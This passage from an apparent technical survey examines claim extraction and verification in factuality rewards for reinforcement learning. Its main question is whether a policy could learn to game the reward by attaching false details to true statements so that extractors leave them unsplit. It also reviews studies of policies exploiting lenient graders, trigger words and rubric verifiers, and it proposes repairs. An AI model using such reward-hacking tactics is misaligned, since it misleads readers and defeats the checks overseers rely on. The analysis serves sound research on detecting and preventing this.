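The number of checklist items doesn't depend on how the extractor divides the answer. If the checklist includes where Brandt trained, the clause about Vienna contradicts that item even if the extractor doesn't make it a separate claim. This check can miss a false detail that the checklist doesn't cover.

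The third part is the average score of the extracted claims, each scored from 0 to 1 by a model trained to predict whether a claim is true. In the best-performing setting, this average had half the factual weight and the two checklist terms had a quarter each. Merging claims doesn't change the checklist terms, so this weighting halves the gain from merging but leaves the threshold unchanged. Training on the average alone raised FActScore to 69.6%, compared with 61.2% for the mixture, but on another benchmark it cut recall from 0.681 to 0.369. Relying more on the checklist therefore has benefits beyond limiting the effect of merged claims, though a reward based only on the checklist reached just 48.8%.

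### A reward with no claims to merge

A separate group, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, removed the extractor from the reward. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward is

reward = 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

The verifier, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, is given the question, the entire answer and eight retrieved passages in a single pass, without a list of claims. Checking the whole answer at once avoids reprocessing documents for each claim, and the researchers report two to four times the throughput of a VeriScore reward, depending on answer length. The passages come from up to ten web pages that they collected for each question before training, so the system doesn't have to search the web for every new answer.

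The binary reward doesn't use an extractor, so a long sentence can't distort a claim count. Two errors can't be counted as one in an average, and combining a false part with true ones in a single claim can't raise the reward. The all-or-nothing rule above differs because it computes its 0 or 1 from extracted claims.

The verifier can still make mistakes. The whole answer is now, in effect, one very large merged claim, and the verifier has to find the false part. If it misses the clause about Vienna, the answer gets full marks. The clause also passes if none of the eight passages mentions Brandt's education, because the verifier checks whether the evidence contradicts the answer, not whether it supports it. A policy could still benefit from wording that makes errors harder to notice, but only if the verifier misses them, not because of how the claims are counted.

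The researchers also tried a VeriScore reward that gives 1 when precision is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This version still uses an extractor, but merging changes the reward only when precision is close to the cut-off. The Brandt sentence with nine other true claims earns 1 in all three cases, since even the lowest precision is 0.9. Unfortunately, the reward also doesn't penalize an error in such an answer when the error is split into its own claim. This version also reduced the quality of the model's general answers, which the researchers attribute to the reward's sensitivity to writing style.

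Dropping the extractor doesn't seem to make training less effective. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, the share of incorrect claims in long answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with a VeriScore reward. The score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. Luo and colleagues used both rewards as baselines. Across five models, the average VeriScores after training were within 0.7 points of each other, and neither reward consistently produced higher scores.

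The binary reward favors short answers, because writing less is the safest way to avoid contradictions. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, the policy produced very short, uninformative answers. With a suitable penalty, the average number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

### When accurate writers lose out

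A verifier that rejects every mixed claim gives no credit for false parts, but it can be unfair to people and models that write long sentences. Suppose two writers state the same twelve facts about the clinic, and both get the same one wrong. The first uses twelve short sentences and scores 11/12, or 0.917. The second uses four sentences with three facts each, and the extractor splits none of them. The verifier rejects the sentence with the error, so the second writer scores 3/4, or 0.75.

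With more errors, the score depends on where they fall. If both writers get three facts wrong, the first scores 0.75. The second also scores 0.75 if the errors are all in one sentence, but only 0.25 if they are in three different sentences. The strict rule penalises scattered errors much more heavily than clustered ones, although the reader sees the same number of errors either way.

Unsplit claims can lower a writer's score even when the writer makes no mistakes. If all twelve facts are true, both writers have a precision of 1. With a target of K = 12, the first writer's F1 is 1.0, but the second has only four supported claims and an F1 of 0.5. The first term of the VeriScore-based reward is 12/13 (0.923) for the first writer and 4/5 (0.8) for the second. A policy trained on either number would have some reason to write shorter sentences, which might help extraction but would not always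 help the reader.

VeriScore produces some of these longer claims on purpose, because its extractor keeps an event together with its details. Song and colleagues give the example "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S.", which they treat as one claim with three parts. An answer that named the wrong state would get no credit for the correct founder and year. They also argue that some statements can't be split without losing essential context, such as a claim about the precedent that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set.

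Missing evidence makes the problem worse, because VeriScore rejects a claim if any part of it is unconfirmed. If a search confirms 90% of true details, each independently, a true claim with three details passes only about 73% of the time (0.9³). The same facts written in short sentences would score 0.9.

Mistaken rejections seem to be fairly common in practice. In a study by Amatya and colleagues, two authors labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims, so the labels are uncertain. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The study doesn't report how many of the wrongly rejected claims had several parts, so merging may explain only some of these errors.

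The same extractor error can therefore help one writer and hurt another, even with the same verifier. The second writer, with one wrong fact out of twelve, gets an expected precision of (3 + *a*)/4 from four merged claims, which exceeds the correct 0.917 only if *a* is above two thirds. But a writer who put nine of the true facts in short sentences and merged only the last three facts, including the false one, would exceed 0.917 once *a* passed one sixth. Writing long sentences throughout usually lowers the score, but a writer can raise it by stating certain facts in short sentences and attaching the doubtful detail to something true.

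## Whether a model could learn to write sentences that stay unsplit

A policy doesn't need to know anything about extractors to benefit from their mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, whatever the reason for their high scores. If answers that attach a doubtful detail to a true statement score better than answers that give the detail its own sentence, the policy may start to attach such details more often. No published training run appears to have shown this happening. The argument that it could happen has four premises:

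1. The wording of a sentence affects whether the extractor splits it.
2. The verifier accepts mixed claims often enough for the unsplit sentence to score better.
3. The answers sampled during training differ enough in structure for the algorithm to pick up the pattern.
4. No other pressure cancels the gain, such as a quality judge or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Does wording affect the split?

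The first premise is probably true. In the veterinary audit, all three merged claims had a detail attached to the main statement, and none joined two full clauses with "and". But nobody seems to have given an extractor the same facts in several sentence structures and counted the failures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Training may also use weaker extractors than evaluation does. At each step of *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, the policy writes eight answers to each of 64 questions, so the extractor must process 512 new answers. That extractor is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 10,187 examples. The paper reports test accuracy for the two models that judge claims, but not for the extractor. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used an even smaller model, Mistral-7B, with eight worked examples in the prompt. *FARCA*, however, uses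 GPT-4o. In the *CREDENCE* tests, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 left claims merged more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash did on the same Wikipedia sentences.

A policy can exploit these failures only if they are also predictable. Suppose an extractor leaves 5% of compound sentences whole. If those sentences are a random 5%, no change of wording will help the policy. But if they are all the sentences with a certain kind of aside, the policy can write more asides of that kind. The published rates of under-splitting don't distinguish between these two cases.

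Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) tested how much this difference matters. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task a program can always solve correctly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. When the checker flipped rewards at random, training took longer but mostly reached a similar level. When it accepted every answer that contained a chosen word, the outcome depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model began its answers with the word, still did mostly correct arithmetic, and stopped improving too early. With "python", it wrote what looked like code and made up the output.

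*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports resulting accuracies of 85.6% with a sound checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

In another test, Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one on either side with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results. The rate of under-splitting therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will exploit it.

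Random extraction errors were also fairly benign in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision, and the researchers could compute those features exactly. When the reward system randomly added or dropped cited features, the models learned less but didn't learn to exploit the errors.

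### Does the verifier accept enough errors?

The second premise holds for only some sentences, because the acceptance rate of roughly 45% is above the break-even point for some combinations of sentence and answer and below it for others. That rate also comes from an evaluation system, and a verifier used in training may behave differently.

For example, *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* takes part of its reward from a model that judges claims without retrieved evidence. The 14-billion-parameter version was right 83.5% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. Its training data contained two supported claims for every refuted one, which might make it lean towards accepting claims. The paper does not report how often it accepts mixed claims.

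A policy might learn to exploit an acceptance rate near one half if it has no better way to earn reward. Gupta and Joshi report that when the arithmetic checker responded to a trigger only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. But in arithmetic, answering correctly was a better option than using the trigger, because a correct answer earned the full reward every time and the models could learn to get most answers right. A policy that doesn't know where Brandt trained can't work it out with more practice. It can state a guess in its own sentence, attach the guess to something true, or leave the subject out.

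### Can training find the pattern?

Many of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It reinforces or discourages each answer according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for the group of answers to the same question.

Suppose a policy writes eight answers about Brandt, each with nine other true claims. All eight correctly state when she founded the clinic and how long she ran it, but they treat her training differently. The extractor leaves the attached version whole, and the verifier accepts it once and rejects it once. With factual precision as the reward, the results are:

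| Treatment of Vienna | Answers | Precision | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its own sentence | 4 | 0.917 | −0.029 |
| Attached and unsplit | 2 | 1.000 and 0.900 | +0.004 |
| Left out | 2 | 1.000 | +0.054 |

GRPO normally divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, which doesn't change their order. Training on this group would make the model less likely to write the false detail as a separate sentence and very slightly more likely to attach it. If all eight answers had attached the detail, the algorithm would have no separate version to compare them with and couldn't learn which structure scores better.

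Sampled answers probably vary enough. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* samples at a temperature of 1.0, which normally gives varied wording. Its published settings also include a "top-p" value of 0.05, which would limit the model to the most likely words and make the eight answers almost identical. The 0.05 is probably a misprint, because the policy learned a good deal.

Relative clauses and attached dates are also common in ordinary English, so a policy would produce them from the start without special exploration. Egashira and colleagues found that triggers that were frequent before training usually had more influence than rare ones.

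The other factor in their results was what they call conditional advantage. For a pattern *t*, this is

C(t) = the average true advantage of the answers that contain *t*,

where a perfect checker supplies the rewards. Rewarding a frequent pattern with a negative C(t) made training collapse, while a positive C(t) usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative C(t) faded away. The value for attached details is unknown. It could be negative if those details are often false, or positive if answers with more detail are also more accurate in other respects.

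The gain per sentence is small, but it could still be detectable over a long training run. Under the reward that Chen and colleagues built from VeriScore, the expected reward for an average answer after their training rises by about 0.004 if a sentence with one true and one false part is left unsplit, assuming an acceptance rate of 45%. If half the answers use this pattern and rewards for the same question have a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference would exceed twice its standard error after about 10,000 answers. The 14-billion-parameter run in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* had 13,230 questions, eight answers to each and two passes through the data, or about 212,000 answers. Its reward is different, and a policy changes as it learns, so the comparison only shows that a gain of this size could be detectable.

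To gain from under-splitting, the policy would also have to be selective, attaching doubtful details to other claims and giving reliable ones their own sentences. A model may have enough information to do this. The base Qwen2.5-14B model, before fine-tuning and with only a few examples in the prompt, judged claims of this kind correctly 81.0% of the time. However, this result doesn't show that a model would use such judgments when deciding how to write a sentence.

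How a method assigns credit could speed up the learning. Ordinary GRPO applies one advantage to the whole answer, so the words about Vienna share it with hundreds of others. *FARCA* has its extractor return the exact text that expresses each fact, and applies the fact's score only to those words. This would directly reward the false clause if the extractor returned the Brandt sentence whole and the verifier accepted it, but would directly penalise the clause if the extractor split the sentence correctly.

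Policies don't always learn to exploit an available flaw. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers put eight biases into language model judges. Policies exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. In another, programming tests accepted some incorrect code, but the amount they accepted didn't grow over 800 steps.

### Leaving the detail out usually pays more

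The fourth premise is the weakest. Leaving Vienna out was the best option in the group of eight answers, and leaving out a false detail is also best under any other reward that depends only on the numbers of supported and unsupported claims. A true statement with a false detail attached counts as one claim, which the verifier will sometimes reject. Without the detail, it still counts as one claim, and an accurate verifier will always accept it. If the sentence contains two true parts, leaving out the false one lets the extractor count both true parts.

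Training on precision should therefore teach a policy to omit doubtful details before it learns to hide them in sentences that stay unsplit. This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that rewarding precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers. Answers that hide a detail can still become more common early in training, because GRPO reinforces every answer that scores above the average, not just the best one. As omission becomes more common, the average rises and these answers fall below it.

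Hiding a false detail makes more sense if something else rewards including it, such as a question that asks where Brandt trained or a judge that prefers fuller answers. In Chen and colleagues' reward, winning the judge's comparison adds 0.1. For the average answer after training, attaching a false detail to one true statement lowers the reward by about 0.013 compared with leaving it out, if the verifier accepts 45% of such claims. The detail would have to raise the chance of winning by 13 percentage points to offset this, which is a lot for one detail among about forty claims. If the verifier accepts 90%, an increase of about 2.4 points would be enough. A quality judge, which designers add to prevent bad writing, could then make hiding errors worthwhile.

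A penalty for moving away from the original model may or may not prevent the change. In its standard form, with strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a pattern by

e^(Δ/β),

where Δ is the reward that the pattern adds. Suppose the original model uses the pattern 10% of the time and Δ is 0.004. With β = 0.05, the rate rises only to about 11%, but with β = 0.001, it rises to 86%. GRPO usually rescales the rewards first, which makes the penalty weaker if they are close together. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* used no such penalty in its main runs, and relied partly on a model of human preferences to keep the writing readable. A relative clause is perfectly readable, so this is unlikely to discourage it.

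A length penalty makes little difference either. The Brandt sentence has 16 words, and so does "Ada Brandt trained in Vienna. She founded the clinic in 1952. She ran it until 1970."

A reward can favour a flaw without the policy learning to exploit it, as in Amatya and colleagues' version of Chen and colleagues' factuality training. Their reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography, because the relevance term was too small to offset the credit for extra facts. Yet every method that gave long answers included such claims in about two fifths of them, and the policy trained on this reward didn't stand out. Their run was much shorter than the original, though, and a longer one might have produced more irrelevant claims.

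### Policies trained against lenient graders

In other tasks, policies have learned to exploit lenient grading. In the access-control experiment, Arunkumar and colleagues tried a reward that checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to cite unnecessary features. One explanation cited eight when only three mattered. The flawed reward reached 0.940, while the true score on unseen cases fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With an exact reward, the true score rose to 0.871.

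The explanations didn't become unusually long, so word counts would not have revealed the problem. A policy that learned to keep sentences unsplit could be equally hard to spot, since the two versions of the Brandt text are the same length. But these experiments used models with about 4 billion parameters and a narrow task, and the damage varied in size between repetitions.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on claims with several parts. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. For a medical question, one criterion might require the answer to name a drug and state its dose. A verifier checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

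The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and another used gpt-oss-120b as a strong one. Every 25 steps, they tested the policy on 300 other questions and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 grade the same answers. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three rejected it.

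Their main measure looks at criteria that the training verifier accepts at one test but didn't accept at the previous one. It is the weighted share of these new credits that are wrong:

| Subject | Weak verifier, first to last | Strong verifier, range |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19–28% |

There was no upward trend with the strong verifier. With the weak one, the training reward kept rising while the three judges' scores levelled off. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same increase on the medical questions, so a larger policy didn't avoid the problem.

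The rising percentages reflect more than exploitation. Once a policy has made the easy improvements, fewer of its new credits will be genuine, so the wrong ones will make up a larger share even if their number stays the same. But scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark, confirm that training with the weak verifier went wrong. The medical policy trained with it reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong verifier kept improving.

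Mahmoud and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to help classify the reasons for all 53,447 wrong credits in the four runs. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. Most of these criteria required both A and B, but the answer supplied only one. The verifier made these errors despite an explicit instruction in the grading prompt to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. In another 16.6%, the answer contained the main claim but lacked a required reason, contrast or qualifier.

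This is good evidence that training can increase how often partly satisfied requirements get undeserved credit, but much weaker evidence that a policy would learn to write sentences that stay unsplit.

The rubric's compound criteria were fixed in advance, so the policy couldn't combine two requirements into one. It also didn't need to write anything false, because an answer that named the drug and omitted the dose could get the credit. A mixed claim, by contrast, contains a false statement that the verifier overlooks.

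The policy didn't learn to target compound criteria. If it had, their share of the wrong credits should have grown during training, but the mix of errors barely changed. The mix was also nearly the same for the weak and strong verifiers, although the weak one gave about seven times as many wrong credits.

That lack of specialisation isn't strong evidence against the exploit. The policy never saw the rubric during training, so it couldn't tell which criteria had several parts, but it does control the structure of its own sentences. The results also come from one training run per setting, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the details.

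Accuracy declined even with the strong verifier. When the three judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model to the trained medical policy on 78.4% of questions. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, which would encourage a policy to include a doubtful detail rather than leave it out.

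### When training controls the splitting directly

A second indirect case involves the extractor instead of the policy. In DyDecomp, the method from Lu and colleagues, a small network with 4.73 million parameters decides whether to split each claim. If it chooses to split, a large language model divides the claim in two, and the network considers the new claims in turn. Its reward for a split is the change in the verifier's confidence:

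reward = average confidence in the new claims − confidence in the original claim.

The verifier itself doesn't change. The reward has no term for whether the verdict is correct, because the new claims have no human labels.

DyDecomp produced the highest confidence of five splitting methods on claims with two or four facts from ChatGPT's biographies, in all six combinations of claim size and verifier prompt. But its accuracy was the lowest in five of the six. Its confidence averaged 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the other methods, and its accuracy averaged 0.63, compared with 0.74. On PerplexityAI's claims, both confidence and accuracy rose.

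Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the training over-optimised confidence on the ChatGPT claims, but describe the result as a negligible improvement in accuracy. They blame the verifier's limited ability to judge more complex claims. The lower accuracy may also be misleading, because most of the four-fact claims were false and a method could score well by rejecting nearly all of them. When Magomere and colleagues repeated the test with balanced accuracy, DyDecomp scored 77.4% on the four-fact claims and FActScore's prompt scored 61.6%.

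Magomere and colleagues describe DyDecomp as under-splitting because it returned fewer than two claims per input on average, even for whole answers. This is surprising, since its verifier was generally most confident about single facts. One possible explanation is that a split can lower confidence and earn a negative reward, while stopping presumably earns zero.

Their own extractor also returned fewer claims when its reward depended only on the output format and the verifier's success. Its F1 score with a reward that took confidence into account rose from 67.5% to 72.7% on PerplexityAI's claims, which resembled the training data, but fell from 68.6% to 64.9% on a different set of ChatGPT answers. Coarser splitting may not be the only cause, because a version with a simpler right-or-wrong reward kept slightly more claims per answer, yet its score on the ChatGPT set fell further, to 58.9%.

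Both cases show that training can reduce splitting when the model being trained decides how to split and the verifier's response determines the reward. A policy that writes answers has much less control because it can influence the extractor only through its wording. The small gain from one sentence is also only one of many things that affect the answer's reward.

### Telling an exploit from a change of style

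Published studies of factuality training report measures such as precision, the number of claims, answer length and overall quality. None appears to have measured sentence structure or the number of parts per claim before and after training, so the exploit has not been demonstrated. The usual measures can't show whether it occurs, because a drop in the number of claims, for instance, could mean that the policy is merging claims or leaving information out.

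Longer sentences wouldn't prove that a policy had learned to exploit under-splitting, because training can change a model's style for other reasons. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* used Llama-3-8B to turn lists of single claims into natural paragraphs for some of its training data. A model trained on those paragraphs might copy Llama's way of combining facts, even though no reward favoured it. This could affect the score, but it wouldn't hide errors more than true statements.

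To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to count true and false parts separately. The following invented counts are for a small set of answers to the same questions, before training and after three different outcomes:

| | Merged claims with only true parts | Mixed claims | False atomic claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Longer sentences throughout | 18 | 2 | 8 |
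| Easily caught errors left out | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Learned exploit | 9 | 5 | 3 |

When sentences become longer throughout, both kinds of merged claim double. In the exploit, only the mixed claims increase.

A policy can appear to have learned an exploit when it has only stopped making some easily caught errors. The share of errors that sit in mixed claims rises from one in ten to one in four because the policy makes fewer of the errors that the system catches, while the one that the system misses remains. A rising share therefore indicates an exploit only if the number of mixed claims rises as well.

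A second training run, with an extractor that splits compound sentences more reliably, would help to establish why mixed claims increased. The increase should shrink or disappear if the policy had learned to exploit failures to split, but remain if it had only picked up a preference for longer sentences from its training data or a quality judge.

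## How to catch and repair unsplit claims, and what it costs

The most direct repair is an extractor that splits more reliably, which is also useful for a control experiment. Other repairs keep the same extractor and change how the verifier reaches its verdict or how the reward counts it.

### Checking and rewriting the list of claims

*CREDENCE* adds a repair loop after extraction. For each input sentence, it works as follows:

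1. Three checks examine the list of claims. The grammar check looks for merged claims, another check looks for names, dates and numbers that the extractor dropped, and a third looks for near-duplicates.
2. If the list passes all three checks, the loop keeps it and stops.
3. Otherwise, fixed rules split merged claims at a grammatical boundary, add missing names or numbers to the claim closest in meaning, and delete duplicates.
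4. If problems remain, the language model receives the original sentence, the faulty list and a description of the faults, and rewrites the list once.

The researchers also tested the rules and the rewrite separately. The table shows the percentage of claims that the grammar check flagged.

| Extractor and test set | Before repair | Rules only | Rewrite only | Full loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, social media | 8.7% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
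| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Phi-3-mini, social media | 13.8% | 5.7% | 7.2% | 7.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, Wikipedia | 4.7% | 4.7% | 7.2% | 4.7% |
| Gemma-3-12b, social media | 3.6% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-12b, Wikipedia | 3.9% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 3.9% |

According to the paper's abstract, the rules remove 47–100% of violations, but reductions that large appear only on the social-media set. The researchers built that set using the same conjunction-splitting logic as the rules. On Wikipedia and news sentences, the rules alone did not lower any model's violation rate by more than 0.2 percentage points.

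*CREDENCE* also proves that, with a perfect parser, applying the rules repeatedly never increases the number of compound boundaries and must eventually stop. In tests on 8,800 examples, a second and third pass improved nothing. On Wikipedia, though, the rules stopped with 6.6% of Qwen3-8B's claims still flagged, probably because the proof assumes a split at every boundary the check detects, while the actual program applies a few cautious patterns.

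The model's rewrite can fix faults the rules miss, but it can also undo a good split. On the social-media set, about 4% of rewrites increased the share of merged claims. In one case, the extractor had correctly separated the claim that a vaccine reduced symptoms from the claim that 3,200 volunteers had tested it, but the rewrite put the volunteers back into a relative clause. The researchers found this tends to happen when the model tries to restore missing details. With Phi-3-mini, rewriting alone raised the flagged rate on news from 5.2% to 8.9%.

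Restoring dropped details is still worthwhile. With the full loop, Qwen3-8B preserved 88.4% of the names, dates and numbers in news sentences, up from 83.3%. On a single graphics card, the loop took 26.5 seconds per example, about a third longer than the 19.8 seconds for extraction alone.

The grammar check is used both to select claims for repair and to measure the result, so a fault it can't detect stays in the list and isn't counted as a failure of the loop. For the Brandt sentence, the best likely outcome is two claims, "Ada Brandt trained in Vienna" and "Ada Brandt founded the clinic in 1952 and ran it until 1970." The check would pass the second claim because its two verbs share a subject. The split would be incomplete, but it would isolate the false part.

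### Training an extractor to split

Magomere and colleagues changed the extractor itself. They had a 405-billion-parameter Llama model write about 13,700 worked examples, then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. The examples follow four steps: find the checkable content, rewrite it so that it makes sense on its own, note relationships such as cause or attribution, and write the claims. They then trained the smaller model further with reinforcement learning on 2,300 labelled inputs.

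The reward adds three terms of equal weight, for correct formatting, for the verifier's success and for a checklist of claim quality. In the version they adopted, the verifier term is

1 − (p − ℓ)²,

where *p* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gives for each claim being supported, and *ℓ* is 1 if the original text is fully supported and 0 if it isn't.

This term doesn't always favour splitting. The Brandt sentence has *ℓ* = 0 because of the error about Vienna. Suppose the verifier gives the split claims probabilities of 0.05, 0.95 and 0.95. Their geometric mean is 0.36, for a reward of 0.87. If the verifier gives the whole sentence a probability of 0.6, the reward for leaving it whole is only 0.64, so splitting is better. But if the verifier gives the whole sentence 0.2, the reward for leaving it whole is 0.96. Splitting is then worse, because the two true claims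 raise the geometric mean and move it further from 0. This may be one reason why training on the verifier's success alone led to coarser claims.

The checklist counteracts that pressure. It requires a single proposition per claim and also covers missing qualifiers, unclear references and invented content. Magomere and colleagues trained the extractor on the worked examples with and without the checklist. Adding it raised the average from 2.03 to 2.36 claims per sentence on PerplexityAI's biographies, and from 4.43 to 5.22 claims per answer on ChatGPT's answers to questions about world knowledge. Macro-F1 for the verdicts rose by 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points, respectively.

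Across all six test settings, the trained extractor averaged a macro-F1 of 71.75%. The same model and prompt without training scored 69.17%, VeriScore's prompt 69.76% and DyDecomp 65.91%. The 405-billion-parameter model scored 71.07% with the prompt alone, so training brought a much smaller extractor up to its level. On the questions about world knowledge, however, training lowered the score from 68.57% to 67.23%. Macro-F1 measures whether the final verdicts are right, so it can't show how many merged claims remain.

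### Partial verdicts and coverage reports

If some merged claims will always get through, the verifier needs a way to handle them. The strictest rule treats the whole claim as refuted if any part is refuted, but this helps only if something has already separated the parts. A partial-support label relies less on the extractor, because the verifier can apply it to a whole sentence.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such a label to grade answers to 222 clinical questions. They asked 14 language models to back each claim with an exact quotation from medical guidelines. A judge model then read each sentence with its quotations and labelled it fully supported, partially supported, unsupported or contradicted. For 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims, the quotations supported at least part of the sentence, but they supported all of it for only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4,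 the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. The decision whether to count partial support can therefore turn a near-perfect score into a poor one and change how far apart two models appear.

Sentence length explains only some of the gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. Longer sentences were less likely to be fully supported, and Claude Opus 5 wrote more of them, but it also scored lower than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length.

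The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. On 70 cases, the judge agreed with two human annotators almost as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.86 with one annotator and 0.81 with the other, compared with 0.85 between the two humans (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The sample was small and both annotators co-wrote the study, but the result is encouraging given the old worry that people can't agree on what counts as "partial".

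But partial support doesn't mean that part of the claim is false. In one of Claude Opus 5's answers, a sentence recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, while the quotation confirmed the aspirin and the dose but didn't mention the 12 weeks. None of the model's 645 graded sentences contradicted its quotations. When Zhang and colleagues searched the guideline sections the model had read, they found enough evidence to raise the share of its sentences that were fully supported from 37.1% to 85.1%. A system that uses the partial-support label in a reward would need to separate false parts from parts that lack a supporting quotation.

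Another option is to make the verifier report how much of the claim the evidence covers. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) built this into a fact-checker in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*. If the model labelled a claim as supported but reported too little coverage, the program changed the verdict to "not enough information". In the main single-search test, on 293 claims, the rule never changed a verdict. In a separate comparison of ten models, it changed 15 verdicts for one model, whose validation rules together reduced its number of correct verdicts by a net 15.

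The rule relies on the coverage reported by the same model that made the original judgment. If the verifier misses the clause about Vienna, it will probably report that the evidence covers the whole sentence, and the rule won't apply. The rule will also discard correct verdicts along with wrong ones if the verifier habitually reports low coverage.

The same study gives a reason to let a program work out the final label. In 27 cases, across eight of the ten models, the model's own label was the opposite of what all its confident assessments of individual passages implied. In 19 of those cases, the passage assessments pointed to the right label.

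*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that works this way. Two model roles propose quotations for and against a claim, and an auditing model judges what each quotation establishes without knowing which side proposed it. A program then applies a fixed rule to the accepted quotations. The verdict is "supported" if they only support the claim, "refuted" if they only contradict it, and "conflicting" if some support it, others contradict it and nothing resolves the conflict. The verdict on the Brandt sentence should be "conflicting", as long as the auditor accepts a quotation about her education.

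The system almost never reached that verdict. The test had 300 real-world claims, 45 of them labelled as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, a class that is broader than mixed claims. None of the six versions of the system got any of the 45 right, while a single 9-billion-parameter model acting as judge got seven. With that same model in every role, the system got 164 of the 300 claims right and used more than four times as many tokens as the single judge, which got 186 right. Asking the judge five times and taking the majority verdict used about as many tokens as the system and got 196 right. The rule for combining findings is sensible, but the step before it rarely accepts evidence on both sides, so the rule rarely has conflicting findings to combine.

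### Each part needs its own evidence

Splitting a claim gives the verifier several smaller questions, but it doesn't ensure that the evidence answers them. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied this with rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news. They split 399 complex claims into 1,169 parts, and annotators labelled each part and marked the passages that bore on it. The language model Qwen3-14B then judged the original claims under different conditions:

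| What the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Parts without labels, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

The best condition beat the unsplit baseline by 0.06. On MMM-Fact, a large fact-checking dataset, splitting instead lowered macro-F1 by 0.07, from 0.755 to 0.688. In that test, the model received the same evidence for every part, and the parts had no labels. The same treatment made no significant difference on a third dataset, about COVID-19.

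Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable label. Their results show that both matter, but the gain of 0.06 and the loss of 0.07 don't isolate the effect of evidence. For the gain, the model received correct labels for the parts, and determining those labels is most of the work of fact-checking them. Without those labels, giving each part its own evidence produced the lowest score in the table.

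Working systems have to predict the labels. Qwen3-14B labeled the parts with a macro-F1 of only 0.569. When it used those labels to judge the original claims, it scored 0.596 with separate evidence for each part and 0.434 with repeated evidence. These two scores come from a smaller test set, so they are only roughly comparable with the table. But the gap between the two scores suggests that a system that splits claims should also search separately for each part, as VeriScore does for each claim.

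These scores are for a single verdict on the original claim, not for factual precision. But factual precision also requires accurate verdicts on the parts, which depend on finding the right evidence.

### Counting parts in the reward

The reward can also be made less sensitive to where the extractor draws the boundaries. One way is to weight each claim by its number of parts:

weighted precision = Σ nᵢvᵢ / Σ nᵢ,

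where nᵢ is the number of parts in claim *i*, and vᵢ is 1 if the verifier accepts the claim and 0 if it doesn't. Another way is to keep ordinary claim counts for supported claims but add every false part to the denominator:

supported claims / (supported claims + false parts).

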